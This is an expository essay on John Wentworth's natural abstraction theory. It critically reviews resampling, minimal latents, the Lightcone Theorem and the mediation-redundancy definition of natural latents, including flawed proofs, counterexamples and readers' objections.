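| 1,000,000 | 141 | 14 | 1.4 |

If the number of measurements grows while the number of rounds stays fixed, the drift goes to zero and resampling conserves the length. In the opposite case, the drift grows without bound and resampling conserves nothing. If both grow at the same rate, the average ends up about 1.4σ from where it started. So X^∞ is not well defined for an infinite system until we specify how to take the two limits.

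Wentworth wrote that he would handle this difficulty "mainly by ignoring" it and hoped that a mathematician would clean it up later. He described his standard of proof as "physics-level rigor" and expected his proofs to contain subtle errors but the results to predict reality anyway.

In practice, Wentworth counts information as conserved if it survives many rounds of resampling. That is sensible, but it requires deciding how many rounds are enough. The length of the stick lasts for roughly n rounds and the identity of the bent coin for an astronomical number, yet both are good summaries of the data. Wentworth and Lorell later avoided the question by resampling only once, though their first published proof for that version failed, as Lorell (2025) explains.

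### Does a local system stay local?

In the 2022 post, Wentworth sketches proofs of two theorems about resampling. The first is that if the original distribution factors over some graph, then P[X^∞ | X^0] factors over the same graph. Once we know how fast the gear is turning, only the vibration of its atoms remains unknown. If the theorem holds, we can study the vibration in one piece of metal by looking only at the pieces that touch it. Wentworth thinks people can reason about a complicated world mainly because of this kind of locality.

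His proof starts from three facts. After a long enough time, further redraws no longer change the distribution P[X^t | X^0]. To redraw a variable, we only need the values of its neighbours, because the neighbours form a Markov blanket around it. And the starting values affect a redraw only through the current values. Putting these together, he gets

P[X_i^∞ | X^0, all other variables in X^∞] = P[X_i^∞ | X^0, neighbours of i in X^∞].

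Each variable therefore still depends on the rest only through its neighbours. Wentworth gets from this to a factorization over the whole graph by citing a standard result, the Hammersley–Clifford theorem.

That result assumes that every combination of values has positive probability. This assumption fails when resampling conserves something, because any combination that conflicts with the conserved value has probability zero given that value. A small example shows that this matters. Six people sit in a ring, each wearing a red, green or blue hat, with no two neighbours in the same colour. All 66 such arrangements are equally likely. Redrawing one person's hat can change it only if both neighbours are wearing the same colour. In six of the arrangements, such as red, green, blue, red, green, blue, nobody's hat can ever change. Resampling can move between any two of the other 60, so if it starts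 from one of them, it conserves only the fact that the arrangement is not one of the frozen six.

Suppose that the first and fourth people are both wearing red. In the original distribution, the second and third wear green and blue in either order, and so do the fifth and sixth, independently. Two of the four possible arrangements are frozen. In the other two, the second person's hat always matches the sixth person's. So given what resampling conserves, we can infer the sixth person's hat from the second's, even after conditioning on the hats of the first and fourth people, who separate them. The distribution no longer factors over the ring, so the theorem is false as stated.

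By March 2023, Wentworth had told Lang, Chan and Jenner that his proof of the theorem was incorrect. He had also hoped to use the theorem to show that, given the conserved information, the detailed state of a system follows a distribution that spreads probability as evenly as a few fixed averages allow. He told them that this proof was wrong too, and that he thought the claim itself was 80 per cent likely to be false.

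The failure of exact locality may matter less in large systems. In a ring of ten thousand people, whatever resampling conserves will make two small groups on opposite sides only slightly dependent on each other. Distant parts of a large system could therefore be approximately independent even when exact factorization fails, which is what Wentworth needs for the connection to his earlier definition.

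### Why whatever survives distance also survives resampling

The second theorem connects the two definitions. Let F(X) contain everything that resampling conserves, and take any infinite sequence of nested Markov blankets B₁, B₂, B₃, ... that do not overlap. The claim is that

I(B₁; Bₙ | F(X)) → 0 as n grows.

In the gear, the blankets could be successive layers of metal. If resampling conserves only the overall rotation, once we know the rotation we can learn nothing more about the rattling of one layer from the rattling of a layer far away.

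The central step of the argument does not depend on the faulty proof of locality. By the Telephone Theorem, information about B₁ that reaches distant layers must travel through a constraint fₙ(Bₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Bₙ₊₁). Suppose for simplicity that the constraint is exact, and redraw one variable. Since the blankets do not overlap, this variable belongs to at most one of them. If it belongs to none, the constraint's value cannot change. If it belongs to Bₙ, then the next blanket, Bₙ₊₁, does not change, so neither does fₙ₊₁(Bₙ₊₁). The redraw is conditioned on the other variables and gives probability zero to any value that would break the constraint, so fₙ(Bₙ) stays the same too. The same reasoning applies to any number of redraws. The gear's rotation survives because the other pieces of metal are still turning at the old speed, whichever piece we redraw.

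Lang, Chan and Jenner extend this to constraints that hold only in the limit. A redraw changes at most one blanket, and the limit of a sequence does not depend on any one of its terms. In the string example, redrawing every string in the first twenty layers would not change the average that the deeper layers approach. Lang, Chan and Jenner present this as a proof sketch and say they have not formalized it. The argument covers any finite number of redraws, but X^∞ requires infinitely many, so the order of the limits matters here too.

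Finally, Wentworth applies the Telephone Theorem again, to the resampled distribution. Any information that B₁ and a distant Bₙ still share given F must be carried by some constraint. But resampling conserves the value of every such constraint, so F already fixes it, and B₁ and Bₙ share no information given F. This step requires the blankets to remain blankets after we condition on what resampling conserves, which Wentworth obtained from the locality theorem. Without that result, we have a good argument that F contains everything that survives distance, but no proof that distant parts are independent given F.

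The part that holds up still improves on the Telephone Theorem, whose summary depends on which sequence of blankets we choose. F does not depend on this choice, because resampling does not involve blankets, and F contains the summaries for every sequence.

Wentworth describes the two approaches as equivalent and considers their agreement strong evidence that he is on the right track, but he explains that he did not arrive at them independently. He noticed that the Telephone Theorem requires information to be present in many layers, devised resampling to capture this, and only afterwards worked out the intuition about pencils. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if two people had started from different places. The implication also runs only from distance to redundancy. Two neighbouring atoms could be exact copies of each other in some respect that affects nothing else, and resampling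 would conserve that information even though it would not travel any distance.

### How large the summary can be

A comment on *Abstractions as Redundant Information* points out that the theorem assumes F exists, and that Wentworth never shows that a low-dimensional F exists in any realistic setting. Wentworth himself says that no information survives resampling when there are finitely many variables. The commenter argues that with infinitely many, the surviving information will often be infinite, so there is no reason to expect a small summary.

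The claim about the finite case is slightly too strong, since a perfect record of a coin flip survives forever. The claim about the infinite case is right, and Wentworth's own strings illustrate it. Each string in the tree starts a smaller tree of its copies, their copies and so on. The average length of these descendants approaches a limit in deeper and deeper layers. This limit is typically within σ of the string's own length, and no finite number of redraws can change it. So resampling conserves a separate noisy measurement of every string in the tree. F contains infinitely many of these numbers, although predicting the original length from a distant layer requires only one number.

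Trees are an extreme case because the number of strings doubles with each step away from the start. In a solid block of metal, the number of atoms at a given distance grows only with the square of the distance, so there are far fewer places to keep copies. A small summary is therefore more plausible for a gear than for the strings, but this argument comes from physics, not from the theorem.

Resampling one variable at a time can also make the summary too large. Lang, Chan and Jenner imagine a system that contains every variable exactly twice. Resampling either copy restores its value from the other, so everything is conserved, including details that nobody would call abstract. They suggest resampling several variables at once, so that only information present in many places survives. A pair of exact copies would then lose its information when both were resampled together. They add that there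 is no principled way yet to choose how many variables to resample. The choice would matter because physical systems contain many tightly coupled neighbours.

### Whose probabilities, and which parts

The same commenter asks what it means to redraw part of the physical world. They understand this as forgetting the state of one patch of a gear, predicting it from knowledge of physics and the other patches, and then picking a value at random from that prediction. If the universe contains no real randomness, the probabilities depend on what the predictor knows, and so do the abstractions. An observer who knew the position of every atom would have nothing to redraw, because the other atoms and the observer's knowledge would always determine the missing one. For that observer, the mutual information between X^0 and X^∞ is zero, since nothing was uncertain to begin with.

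In reply to another comment, Wentworth said that all of his calculations take place in a "God's eye" model. He expected that an agent inside that model could usefully measure only the natural abstractions, and he planned to work out later which models are compatible with a given set of them. The definition therefore does not depend on the agent's own beliefs. But if the God's-eye model describes a single world in which everything has a definite state, this approach does not explain where the model's probabilities come from. Chaos is probably the best explanation, but as with the box of gas, it works only for observers who care about the distant future.

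The reader Wentworth was answering had asked why he did not simply define abstractions as the ingredients of models that predict well. The reader argued that "it is nighttime" and "illegal" are useful ingredients of such models but have no particular location. Wentworth replied that building good predictive models is the inverse of the problem he was working on, and that he expected it to become easier once he had solved his own. Another reader asked whether a blob of random noise would count as an abstraction. Wentworth answered that if several blobs have the same average and spread, those are the abstract information, and if the blobs have nothing in common, there is none. He expected to need more than mutual information for mathematical concepts such as groups.

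The definition also depends on how we divide the world into variables. A commenter on the pencil example asks where the variables come from, since a list of pencils already consists of high-level objects. If we divided the same matter differently, resampling might not conserve the graphite core. Lang, Chan and Jenner give a clearer example. Two particles are either both left of some point or both right of it, so we can infer from either particle's position which side the other is on, and resampling the positions conserves this bit. But physicists often describe two particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them. Knowing the distance does not help predict which side the centre of mass is on, so the bit disappears the first time we resample the centre of mass.

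Wentworth replied that we should divide a system into variables according to the local structure of physics. He argued that it makes no sense to use variables that mix the states of five distant patches of space. He thinks we can describe the state within a patch however we like without affecting the information it shares with other patches. For pairs of tightly coupled variables, he would resample small sets of neighbours together. Physicists looking for quantities that many separate parts of an environment record have faced the same problem, and several have also settled on spatial locality.

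This seems to me to deal with the two particles however they are arranged. If they are far apart, their centre of mass combines positions that are far apart, and Wentworth excludes it. If they are close together, he resamples both at once, and the bit disappears in either description.

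## Two steps between the definitions: the smallest latent, and exact independence at a finite distance

In December 2022 Wentworth approached abstraction from the side of the learner. A child who sees many trees forms some idea of trees in general. Wentworth models this idea as a latent variable Λ that accounts for whatever the trees have in common. Once the child knows how trees in general grow, looking at one tree should not help her predict another. If X₁, ..., Xₙ are the trees, then

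P[X₁, ..., Xₙ | Λ] = P[X₁ | Λ] · ... · P[Xₙ | Λ],

which is the condition that the bent coin satisfies for its flips.

Far too many latents satisfy it. A complete list of facts about every tree does, because someone who has the list has nothing left to predict. So Wentworth looked for a *minimal latent*, written Λ*, which makes the trees independent and which every other latent that does so contains. "Contains" means that if someone else uses a latent Λ, a person who knows Λ learns nothing more about the trees from Λ*:

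P[X | Λ, Λ*] = P[X | Λ].

Two people who learned about trees separately could have very different theories of them, but both theories would contain Λ*, so it would be a good candidate for what the word "tree" means to both. In their 2025 paper, Wentworth and Lorell turned this idea into theorems about when one agent can translate its latents into another's.

### Where the redundancy comes from

The definition of a minimal latent does not mention copies or repetition, but redundancy follows from it. Suppose there are only two trees. The first tree is itself a latent that makes the two independent, since someone who knows everything about X₁ can't learn anything more about it from X₂. The second tree works just as well. Nobody would use a single tree as a theory of trees, but every valid latent has to contain Λ*, including the silly ones. So someone who knows either tree learns nothing more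 about Λ* from the other:

P[Λ* | X₁, X₂] = P[Λ* | X₁] = P[Λ* | X₂].

With more than two trees, a single tree is usually not a valid latent, because knowing one tree does not make the others independent. But the set of all the trees except one is always valid, because only one tree is left to vary. We can leave out any tree, so removing any one tree from the full set loses no information about Λ*. Wentworth and Lorell later called this condition *insensitivity* and use the same argument to show that every minimal latent satisfies it.

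This also explains why resampling was a good idea. If we resample one tree, our beliefs about Λ* cannot change, because the other trees still justify them. Λ* can therefore depend on the trees only through information that resampling conserves. In February 2022 Wentworth had supported redundancy with an intuition about pencils. Here redundancy follows from requiring a concept that every adequate theory shares. With more than two trees, however, this is the weaker kind of redundancy, and we may not be able to read Λ* from a single tree.

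### When a minimal latent exists

According to Wentworth, a minimal latent exists exactly when the chunks are independent given the information that resampling conserves. He had already proved this for two variables in a post called *A Correspondence Theorem*, without mentioning resampling. That post was about why new scientific theories should reproduce the parts of old theories that worked.

Suppose someone secretly picks a suit and draws one card of that suit from each of two packs. The suit is a minimal latent. Given the suit, the two cards are independent, and we can see the suit on either card. Any other latent that makes the cards independent must also determine the suit. If some value of that latent left both hearts and spades possible, independence would allow a heart from the first pack with a spade from the second, which never happens.

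*A Correspondence Theorem* proves that two variables have a minimal latent only when they share some value exactly, f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), and are independent given that value. The post adds that, in a sense, most distributions don't meet these conditions.

Two flips of a bent coin whose bias is unknown have no minimal latent. If one existed, someone who saw heads on the first flip would have the same beliefs about it as someone who saw either result on the second, because heads on the first flip can occur with both. The same goes for tails on the first flip, so the flips would reveal nothing about the latent. But then knowing the latent would leave the flips as correlated as before, so it would not be a valid latent. Wentworth and Lorell give this as an example with no natural latent even to a good approximation, because two flips are too little data to identify the bias.

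The latents for the flips still differ in size. The coin's identity shares 0.74 bits with the pair of flips, while the first flip, used as a latent, shares a full bit. The coin is therefore smaller, but the first flip does not contain it, because the second flip still gives another 0.21 bits about the coin once the first is known. A reader of Wentworth's post proposed training neural networks to output variables that make their inputs independent, penalising them for the information they use, and checking whether the results match the concepts of other networks and of human science. Such a penalty favours the latent with the fewest bits, so networks could agree on a latent even when no minimal one exists.

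For any number of chunks with finitely many possible states, half of Wentworth's claim has a short proof. Suppose two states of the whole system are both possible given some value of a valid latent Λ. The chunks are independent given Λ, so any state that takes some chunks from one and the rest from the other is also possible. Resampling one chunk at a time can therefore turn one state into the other, so it does not conserve any difference between them. Every valid latent therefore contains everything that resampling conserves.

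This holds even when there is no minimal latent, and *A Correspondence Theorem* uses the two-variable version. Physicists expect to calculate the same gravitational constant from two different sets of measurements. Any future theory whose variables make the two sets independent must then include something that determines this number. The post assumes that the result extends to approximate agreement, which real measurements need, and that we know the true distribution exactly.

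The conserved information may not be enough to make the chunks independent, as with the bent coins, but it can also be too much. In the earlier example of two fair coins and a note of whether they matched, resampling conserves everything, so the minimal latent exists but is a complete description of the system. Any theory that makes the two coins and the note independent has to record the whole system.

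### Letting neighbours stay correlated

Physical systems rarely satisfy Wentworth's condition exactly. Once we know how fast a gear is turning, atoms on opposite sides may be independent, but neighbouring atoms still push on each other. Wentworth therefore weakened the condition for systems with infinitely many chunks. Given Λ, any finite set of chunks must share less than some small ε bits of information with all but finitely many of the others. Each atom in the gear may then remain correlated with finitely many neighbours.

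This also makes the redundancy stronger. If we remove any finite set of chunks from the system, everything that remains is a valid latent, because only the finitely many chunks we removed can still vary. The minimal latent must therefore survive the loss of any finite set of chunks, not just of one. If two trees share some unusual detail exactly, that detail no longer has to be part of everyone's idea of a tree. For an infinite system, this answers Lang, Chan and Jenner's question about how many variables to resample at once, since the condition must hold for any finite number. For a finite system, the question remains open.

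In the opening note of *A Correspondence Theorem*, Wentworth gives the intuition for infinite systems. Either we have unlimited data about a piece of hidden information and can work it out precisely, or it significantly affects only finitely many variables. For example, an endless series of flips lets us work out which of two bent coins produced it, while a scratch that spoils three of the flips affects only those three.

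Wentworth argued that a minimal latent of this weaker kind exists whenever each chunk interacts directly with only a limited number of others. Information must travel far to affect infinitely many chunks, so by the Telephone Theorem many layers must carry it and resampling must conserve it. But this argument relies on his unproved claim that distant parts are independent given what resampling conserves. He also expected the result to hold for nonlocal systems, but wrote that he did not have even a sketch of a proof.

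The weakened condition also fits his own example less well than it seems. He had complained that the concept of a tree should contain only general facts about trees, so that two oaks could remain correlated given the concept. But if there are infinitely many oaks, each is correlated with infinitely many others until we know the facts about oaks. The latent therefore has to contain those facts too, unless ε is large enough to ignore the correlations. One commenter suggested a hierarchy instead, with a latent for each species, then one for each group of similar species, and so on up to trees in general. The same commenter pointed out that we could also group trees by garden, and that we couldn't recover species from summaries of gardens.

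### The Lightcone Theorem

Wentworth still had no result about independence at a specific, finite distance. He found that adding error terms directly to the Telephone Theorem and the resampling argument "gives relatively weak results". In May 2023, with help from Lorell, he took a different approach. He treated the system as though a fixed number of rounds of resampling had already produced it, rather than resampling it forever and studying what survives.

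We draw a starting state X⁰ from the system's distribution. In each round, we choose some variables, no two of them neighbours, and redraw each one given the current values of its neighbours. (In a diagram with arrows, two variables with arrows into the same third variable also count as neighbours.) After T rounds we have a state X^T. Each round preserves the system's distribution, so we can treat X^T as the system we want to describe and X⁰ as a latent behind it. By the Lightcone Theorem, any regions of X^T that are at least 2T steps apart are exactly independent given X⁰.

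In a long row of people, each person whispers a bit to the next, with a mistake one time in ten. We then redraw the bits in ten rounds, alternating between everyone in an odd-numbered place and everyone in an even-numbered place, starting with the odd. If a person's two neighbours have the same bit, the new bit matches it with probability 0.988. If they have different bits, the new bit is a fair coin toss. After the ten rounds, the bits of any two people twenty or more places apart are independent given the starting row. Without the starting row, two people twenty places apart have the same bit 50.6 per cent of the time, so their bits are slightly dependent.

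To see why, suppose we roll all the dice for the redraws in advance, one roll for each person and round. A person's final bit depends on the starting row, her own last roll, her neighbours' rolls in the round before that, and so on back to the first round, when the rolls that matter are at most nine places away. Two people twenty places apart therefore never use the same roll, and the only thing that affects both of them is the starting row, which we already know. The same reasoning works for any graph and any T, even at a distance of 2T − 1, one step less than Wentworth asks for.

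A reader suggested essentially this proof in the comments, and Wentworth replied that it would probably work. His own proof is less direct. He imagines freezing every variable exactly T steps from a chosen region, so that resampling never changes them. These variables form a shell that keeps its starting values, so X⁰ determines the shell's whole history. Nothing else connects the inside with the outside, so the two are independent given X⁰. Freezing the shell changes the process around it, but the change spreads only one step per round, so after T rounds it has not reached the region or anything 2T or more steps from the region. The region and those distant variables therefore behave exactly as they would have without the freezing, and they are independent given X⁰ in the real process too. The theorem is named after this spreading pattern, because in physics the light cone of an event is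 the part of space and time that a signal from it could reach.

Wentworth wrote that the result surprised him, and that a year earlier he would have expected independence only as an approximation for large T.

### What the readers objected to

One commenter found the theorem unsurprising, because if nothing but X⁰ could have affected both of two regions, they must be independent given X⁰. Wentworth agreed that this is obvious in hindsight, but said the hard part had been knowing what to look for.

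The commenter also questioned whether the theorem has anything to do with abstraction. They argued that abstraction is useful because it lets us ignore a great deal of information that *could* matter and does affect the details, but only as noise. The Lightcone Theorem, they said, lets us ignore only information that could never have mattered. Wentworth answered that resampling from X⁰ to X^T throws away a lot of information about X⁰ that could have mattered but that noise almost always wipes out. He planned to remove this information from X⁰ while keeping distant regions independent. The commenter accepted this but asked what the Lightcone Theorem contributed to the plan, since everyone already knew that resampling loses information. By the end of the exchange, they were still unsure why the theorem should be a foundation.

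The best answer is probably the independence, which Wentworth had not managed to prove when he used the conserved information as the latent. With X⁰ as the latent, independence is guaranteed from the start, for finite systems and finite distances. The difficulty is now the size of the latent, because X⁰ is as large as the system it is supposed to summarise.

The same commenter asked why the process has to start in equilibrium, since the proof does not use this. Wentworth confirmed that independence holds for any X⁰, but without equilibrium X^T would not have the system's distribution, so X⁰ would not be a latent for the system. The commenter then pointed out that, *given* X⁰, the final state does not have the system's distribution either. For example, if two distant people always have the same bit, and it is equally likely to be 0 or 1, anyone who knows X⁰ knows the bit. Wentworth replied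 that this is how latents normally work. Rolls of a biased die follow one distribution for someone who knows the bias and another for someone who doesn't, and only the average over all biases has to match what we observe.

Another reader objected that the theorem allows any choice of regions, as long as they are far enough apart. If the abstractions depend on the regions, people who draw different boundaries could arrive at different concepts. Wentworth hoped that different choices would give approximately the same latent, at least for large T. He added that the latent is the whole collection of abstractions at a certain scale, and that he had a different approach to the separate problem of splitting it into individual concepts.

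The objection affects the next step, where Wentworth uses particular regions to compress X⁰, but not the theorem itself, because X⁰ does not depend on the regions and makes every set of sufficiently distant regions independent. In either case, the number of rounds, T, is a free choice that sets the scale at which the system is described. With more rounds, the latent keeps fewer details, but independence is guaranteed only for regions that are farther apart.

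### Shrinking the starting state

As in the earlier definitions, the exact compression of X⁰ keeps only the distribution P[X^T | X⁰]. This discards everything irrelevant, but it keeps far too much. In the row of whisperers, the starting bits in odd-numbered places drop out in the first round, because we redraw them using only their neighbours. After ten rounds, the probability that someone in an even-numbered place has a 1 is a weighted average of the starting bits in the eleven nearest even-numbered places (her own included), moved 22 per cent of the way towards one half. Almost any two different patterns of starting bits in the even places give slightly different probabilities, so the exact summary must keep practically all of those bits, which make up half the row.

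After a hundred rounds, changing one starting bit changes anyone's probability by at most 0.7 percentage points, but the exact summary still has to keep that bit. The distance of 2T is also conservative, because the influence of a starting bit spreads like a random walk. In a hundred rounds it typically moves about ten places, while the theorem guarantees independence only at two hundred. A reader pointed out that physicists have studied the same pattern in quantum many-body systems. Correlations there are exactly zero outside the light cone and usually almost zero near its edge, because disturbances tend to travel more slowly than the maximum speed.

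Wentworth left open the problem of finding a small *approximate* summary. One method he tried was to write the resampling process as a matrix of transition probabilities and break it into independent patterns, each of which shrinks by a fixed factor every round. The patterns that shrink slowly would then be the abstractions. This makes it easy to see what happens over many rounds, but it works badly with information measured in bits, because logarithms become very large in magnitude when probabilities are close to zero. Using the logarithms of the transition probabilities solves that problem but makes it harder to combine many rounds.

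*Information bottleneck* methods also compress one variable while keeping what it reveals about another, and *Natural Abstractions* lists them among the close relatives of Wentworth's work. Applying them here would mean choosing a Λ that shares few bits with X⁰ and many with X^T. This requires deciding how many bits of prediction are worth one bit of storage, which the Lightcone Theorem does not determine.

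Wentworth's other idea comes from statistical mechanics. Divide the system into large regions separated by gaps of width 2T, so that the regions are independent given the latent and

ln P[X_R₁, ..., X_Rₘ | Λ] = ln P[X_R₁ | Λ] + ... + ln P[X_Rₘ | Λ].

If the gaps are narrow compared with the regions, the regions contain most of the system, and we might hope that the sum describes all of it. In a solid block with T = 10, cubes a thousand atoms wide with gaps of twenty atoms between them contain 94 per cent of the atoms. Cubes a hundred atoms wide with the same gaps contain only 58 per cent.

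The regions also help explain why physical summaries are so often totals, such as total energy. Resampling run backwards is still resampling, so distant regions of X⁰ are also independent given X^T. In statistics, the generalised Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem applies to many independent observations with a summary much smaller than the data. Such a summary must be equivalent to a sum of one contribution from each observation, apart from a limited number of exceptions. If the theorem applied here, a sufficiently small Λ would be a sum of contributions from the separate regions, as the energy of a gas is approximately the sum of the energies of its parts.

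That argument leaves out the atoms in the gaps and assumes that a small Λ exists. Wentworth called the step from the regions to the whole system "extremely sketchy" and was still working out how far he could rely on it.

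## The mediation and redundancy definition, with finite errors

The Lightcone Theorem gave Wentworth a latent that makes distant regions exactly independent but is as large as the system it should summarise. He had ideas for shrinking it, but none came with an estimate of the error. In December 2023 he and Lorell included the error in the definition. They defined a natural latent over the chunks X₁, ..., Xₙ as one that satisfies mediation and redundancy, each to within some number of bits that anyone who knows the distribution can calculate. Neither condition involves distance. Chunks that are far apart are more likely to satisfy them, but Wentworth and Lorell assume only that people agree on how to divide the system.

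Mediation is the condition from the minimal latents of 2022, that the chunks are independent given Λ. Its error is the divergence of the true distribution from one in which this independence holds:

D( P[X, Λ] ‖ P[Λ] · P[X₁ | Λ] · ... · P[Xₙ | Λ] ) ≤ ε_med.

The post *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* writes the same quantity as H(X₁|Λ) + ... + H(Xₙ|Λ) − H(X|Λ). This is the extra uncertainty from treating the chunks separately once we know Λ. With two chunks, it equals I(X₁;X₂|Λ), the information they still share given Λ. The mediation condition has kept this form since 2023, while Wentworth and Lorell have tightened the redundancy condition twice.

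### How much one chunk has to reveal

Write X₋ᵢ for all the chunks except Xᵢ. The insensitivity condition of 2023, now called *weak redundancy*, is

I(Λ; Xᵢ | X₋ᵢ) ≤ ε for every i.

The redundancy condition requires only that we can do without any one chunk when estimating Λ. If Λ is the bias of a die and the chunks are 1,000 rolls, any 999 of them give almost the same estimate as all 1,000. A single roll reveals very little about the bias, which the condition allows.

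In 2024 *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* replaced this with *strong redundancy*,

I(Λ; X₋ᵢ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε for every i.

Any single chunk must now give nearly as much information about Λ as all the chunks together. For example, a thermometer in any part of a bucket of water at equilibrium gives the temperature of the whole bucket. The post makes this change because the weak condition, though more general, leads to poor error bounds.

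The September 2025 paper goes further and requires

H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε for every i,

so that one chunk must nearly settle the value of Λ. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a photograph of a bicycle, where any small patch of the bicycle is enough to find its colour.

Each condition implies the one before it, to within the same ε, provided there are at least two chunks. With exactly two chunks, weak and strong redundancy are the same condition, because leaving one chunk out means keeping only the other. With more chunks they can differ greatly. Suppose the latent is a hidden fair bit read by nine sensors, each of which independently misreports it one time in ten. The table gives the latent's error in bits under each condition, for two ways of grouping the sensors into chunks.

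| Chunks | Weak redundancy | Strong redundancy | H(Λ \| Xᵢ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine chunks of one sensor | 0.0035 | 0.464 | 0.469 |
| Three chunks of three sensors | 0.020 | 0.133 | 0.138 |

A single sensor adds almost no information about the bit to what the other eight provide, so the weak error is tiny. One sensor alone predicts the bit poorly, so the other two errors are close to half a bit. Grouping the sensors into chunks makes each chunk a better predictor, but leaving one out also loses more information.

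Weak redundancy also admits latents that are not redundant in the ordinary sense. For example, a complete description of the two fair coins and the note of whether they matched satisfies the weak condition with zero error. It fails strong redundancy by a full bit, because seeing only one of the three leaves one of the description's two bits unknown.

Replacing strong redundancy with conditional entropy limits what a latent may contain besides information about the chunks. For example, the temperature of a gas paired with the winning numbers of an unrelated lottery passes the weak and strong conditions as well as the temperature alone does, because neither a single chunk nor the whole gas carries any information about the lottery. The pair fails the 2025 condition by as many bits as the lottery numbers contain. Wentworth and Lorell call latents of the older kind *stochastic* and those of the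 newer kind *deterministic*.

A comment on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* gives an everyday example. In a cold bathroom, the mirror fogs and you get goose pimples. Once you know the temperature, looking at the mirror gives you no more information about your skin. Once you have seen the mirror, looking at your skin gives you no more information about the temperature. But you still do not know the temperature exactly, so the temperature is a stochastic natural latent and not a deterministic one. The deterministic latent would be whether the room is cold enough to fog the mirror, which you can learn from either the mirror or your skin. Another reader pointed out that the example works only if the mirror fogs and goose pimples appear at about the same temperature.

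Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists with comparable error. They published a proof in August 2025, found that one step was invalid, and published a new proof a year later.

A continuous quantity has to be rounded before it can meet the 2025 condition, even approximately. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* includes a test in which 24 instruments measure one normally distributed quantity, each with an error half as large as the spread of the quantity itself. Leaving out one measurement loses 0.03 bit about the quantity, while keeping only one loses 2.14 bits. Under the 2025 condition the error is infinite, because no finite number of bits can state a continuous quantity exactly. *Approximately Deterministic Natural Latents* therefore takes the latent to be the bias of a die "to reasonable precision". The choice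 of how coarsely to round matters for the coin example below.

### Why a mediator determines everything redundant

The central theorem concerns two latents over the same chunks. Λ makes the chunks independent to within ε_med, and Λ′ satisfies H(Λ′|Xᵢ) ≤ ε_red for every chunk. Then

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red,

so someone who knows the mediator has almost no uncertainty left about the redundant latent. *Approximately Deterministic Natural Latents* compares the mediator to a pipe between two chunks. If the same fact turns up at both ends, it must have come through the pipe.

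When all the errors are zero, Λ′ is a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂. Since X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, Λ′ is independent of itself given Λ. A variable can be independent of itself only if it has no remaining uncertainty, so Λ determines Λ′.

With errors, begin with the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains when we know Λ. Part of it would disappear if we also saw X₁, and part would not:

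H(Λ′ | Λ) = I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | Λ, X₁).

The last term is at most ε_red, because X₁ alone already leaves no more uncertainty than that. To bound the other term, compare X₁ with the pair (Λ′, X₂), which can only share more with X₁ than Λ′ does:

I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ) ≤ I(X₂; X₁ | Λ) + I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ, X₂).

The first term on the right is at most ε_med. The second is at most H(Λ′|X₂), because no variable can provide more information about Λ′ than the uncertainty that remains about it, and H(Λ′|X₂) is at most ε_red. Adding the three pieces gives the bound.

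Wentworth and Lorell prove the same inequality with diagrams. They attach a copy of Λ′ to each of the two chunks, which adds an error of at most ε_red per copy. They then drop the chunks from the diagram, leaving two copies of Λ′ that are nearly independent given Λ.

The proof uses only two chunks, however many the system has. The mediation error for all the chunks together is at least as large as the error for any pair, so ε_med bounds the error for whichever two we pick.

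The proof also makes no assumption about how Λ and Λ′ are related. The 2023 version had to assume that the chunks account for everything the two latents have in common, because otherwise there is a counterexample. Suppose Λ contains the result of a coin toss that is independent of the system, and Λ′ records whether the toss matches some fair bit in X₁. Λ′ alone is independent of every chunk, so it trivially satisfies weak and strong redundancy. But someone who knows Λ, and therefore the toss, can work out the bit in X₁ from Λ′. The 2025 condition excludes this Λ′ because the chunks do not determine it.

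If H(Λ′|Λ) is small, some function of Λ equals Λ′ with high probability. *Approximately Deterministic Natural Latents* leaves open whether this is true, but it follows from a standard inequality in information theory, which shows that if H(Λ′|Λ) is ε bits, the best guess of Λ′ from Λ is wrong with probability at most ε/2. Requiring a small conditional entropy is stricter than requiring that guesses usually succeed. If Λ determines Λ′ completely 99 per cent of the time and otherwise leaves a thousand bits unknown, the best guess is nearly always right, but the conditional entropy is about ten bits.

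### The smallest mediator and the largest redundant latent

A natural latent Λ satisfies both conditions, so it can take either part in the theorem.

Let the natural latent Λ be the redundant latent, and let Λ″ be any other mediator, with error ε″. Then H(Λ|Λ″) ≤ ε″ + 2ε_red, so every mediator determines the natural latent up to this error, which makes the natural latent approximately the smallest mediator. The minimal latents of 2022 were defined by a weaker version of this property, without a finite error. It required only that Λ* give no further information about the chunks once another latent was known, whereas here the other latent approximately determines the value of Λ itself.

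Let Λ instead be the mediator, and let Λ′ be any redundant latent with error ε′. Then H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε′, so the natural latent is the largest redundant latent, containing everything we can read off each chunk separately. If two people use natural latents, both arguments apply, so each latent determines the other to within a few times the errors.

For example, with the two cards of a secretly chosen suit, the suit is a natural latent with no error. The suit together with the exact card from the first pack is another mediator, which is larger than necessary and determines the suit. Whether the suit is red or black is another redundant latent, since either card shows it, and the suit determines it.

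Wentworth and Lorell suggest that these properties are also reasons for different minds to arrive at the same concepts. A system that must predict one part of the world from another through a narrow channel will tend to keep the smallest mediator, and a system that must keep working when any one input fails will tend to track redundant information. They offer this as intuition, and the mathematics doesn't establish it. The theorem covers only latents that are mediators, and a learner under pressure to compress might well drop part of the mediator and accept slightly worse predictions.

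### Alice and Bob

The 2025 paper applies the theorem to two people, Alice and Bob, who give the same probabilities to two observables X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different latents. The observables are independent given either latent. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, without knowing what Bob's is. She has this guarantee if and only if her latent is natural.

If Alice's latent is natural, it is the smallest mediator, so Bob's latent, which is also a mediator, determines it. Conversely, Bob can use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, by the 2022 argument about silly latents that led to redundancy. A guarantee that holds for every latent Bob can use must hold for these two, so each observable alone must determine Alice's latent.

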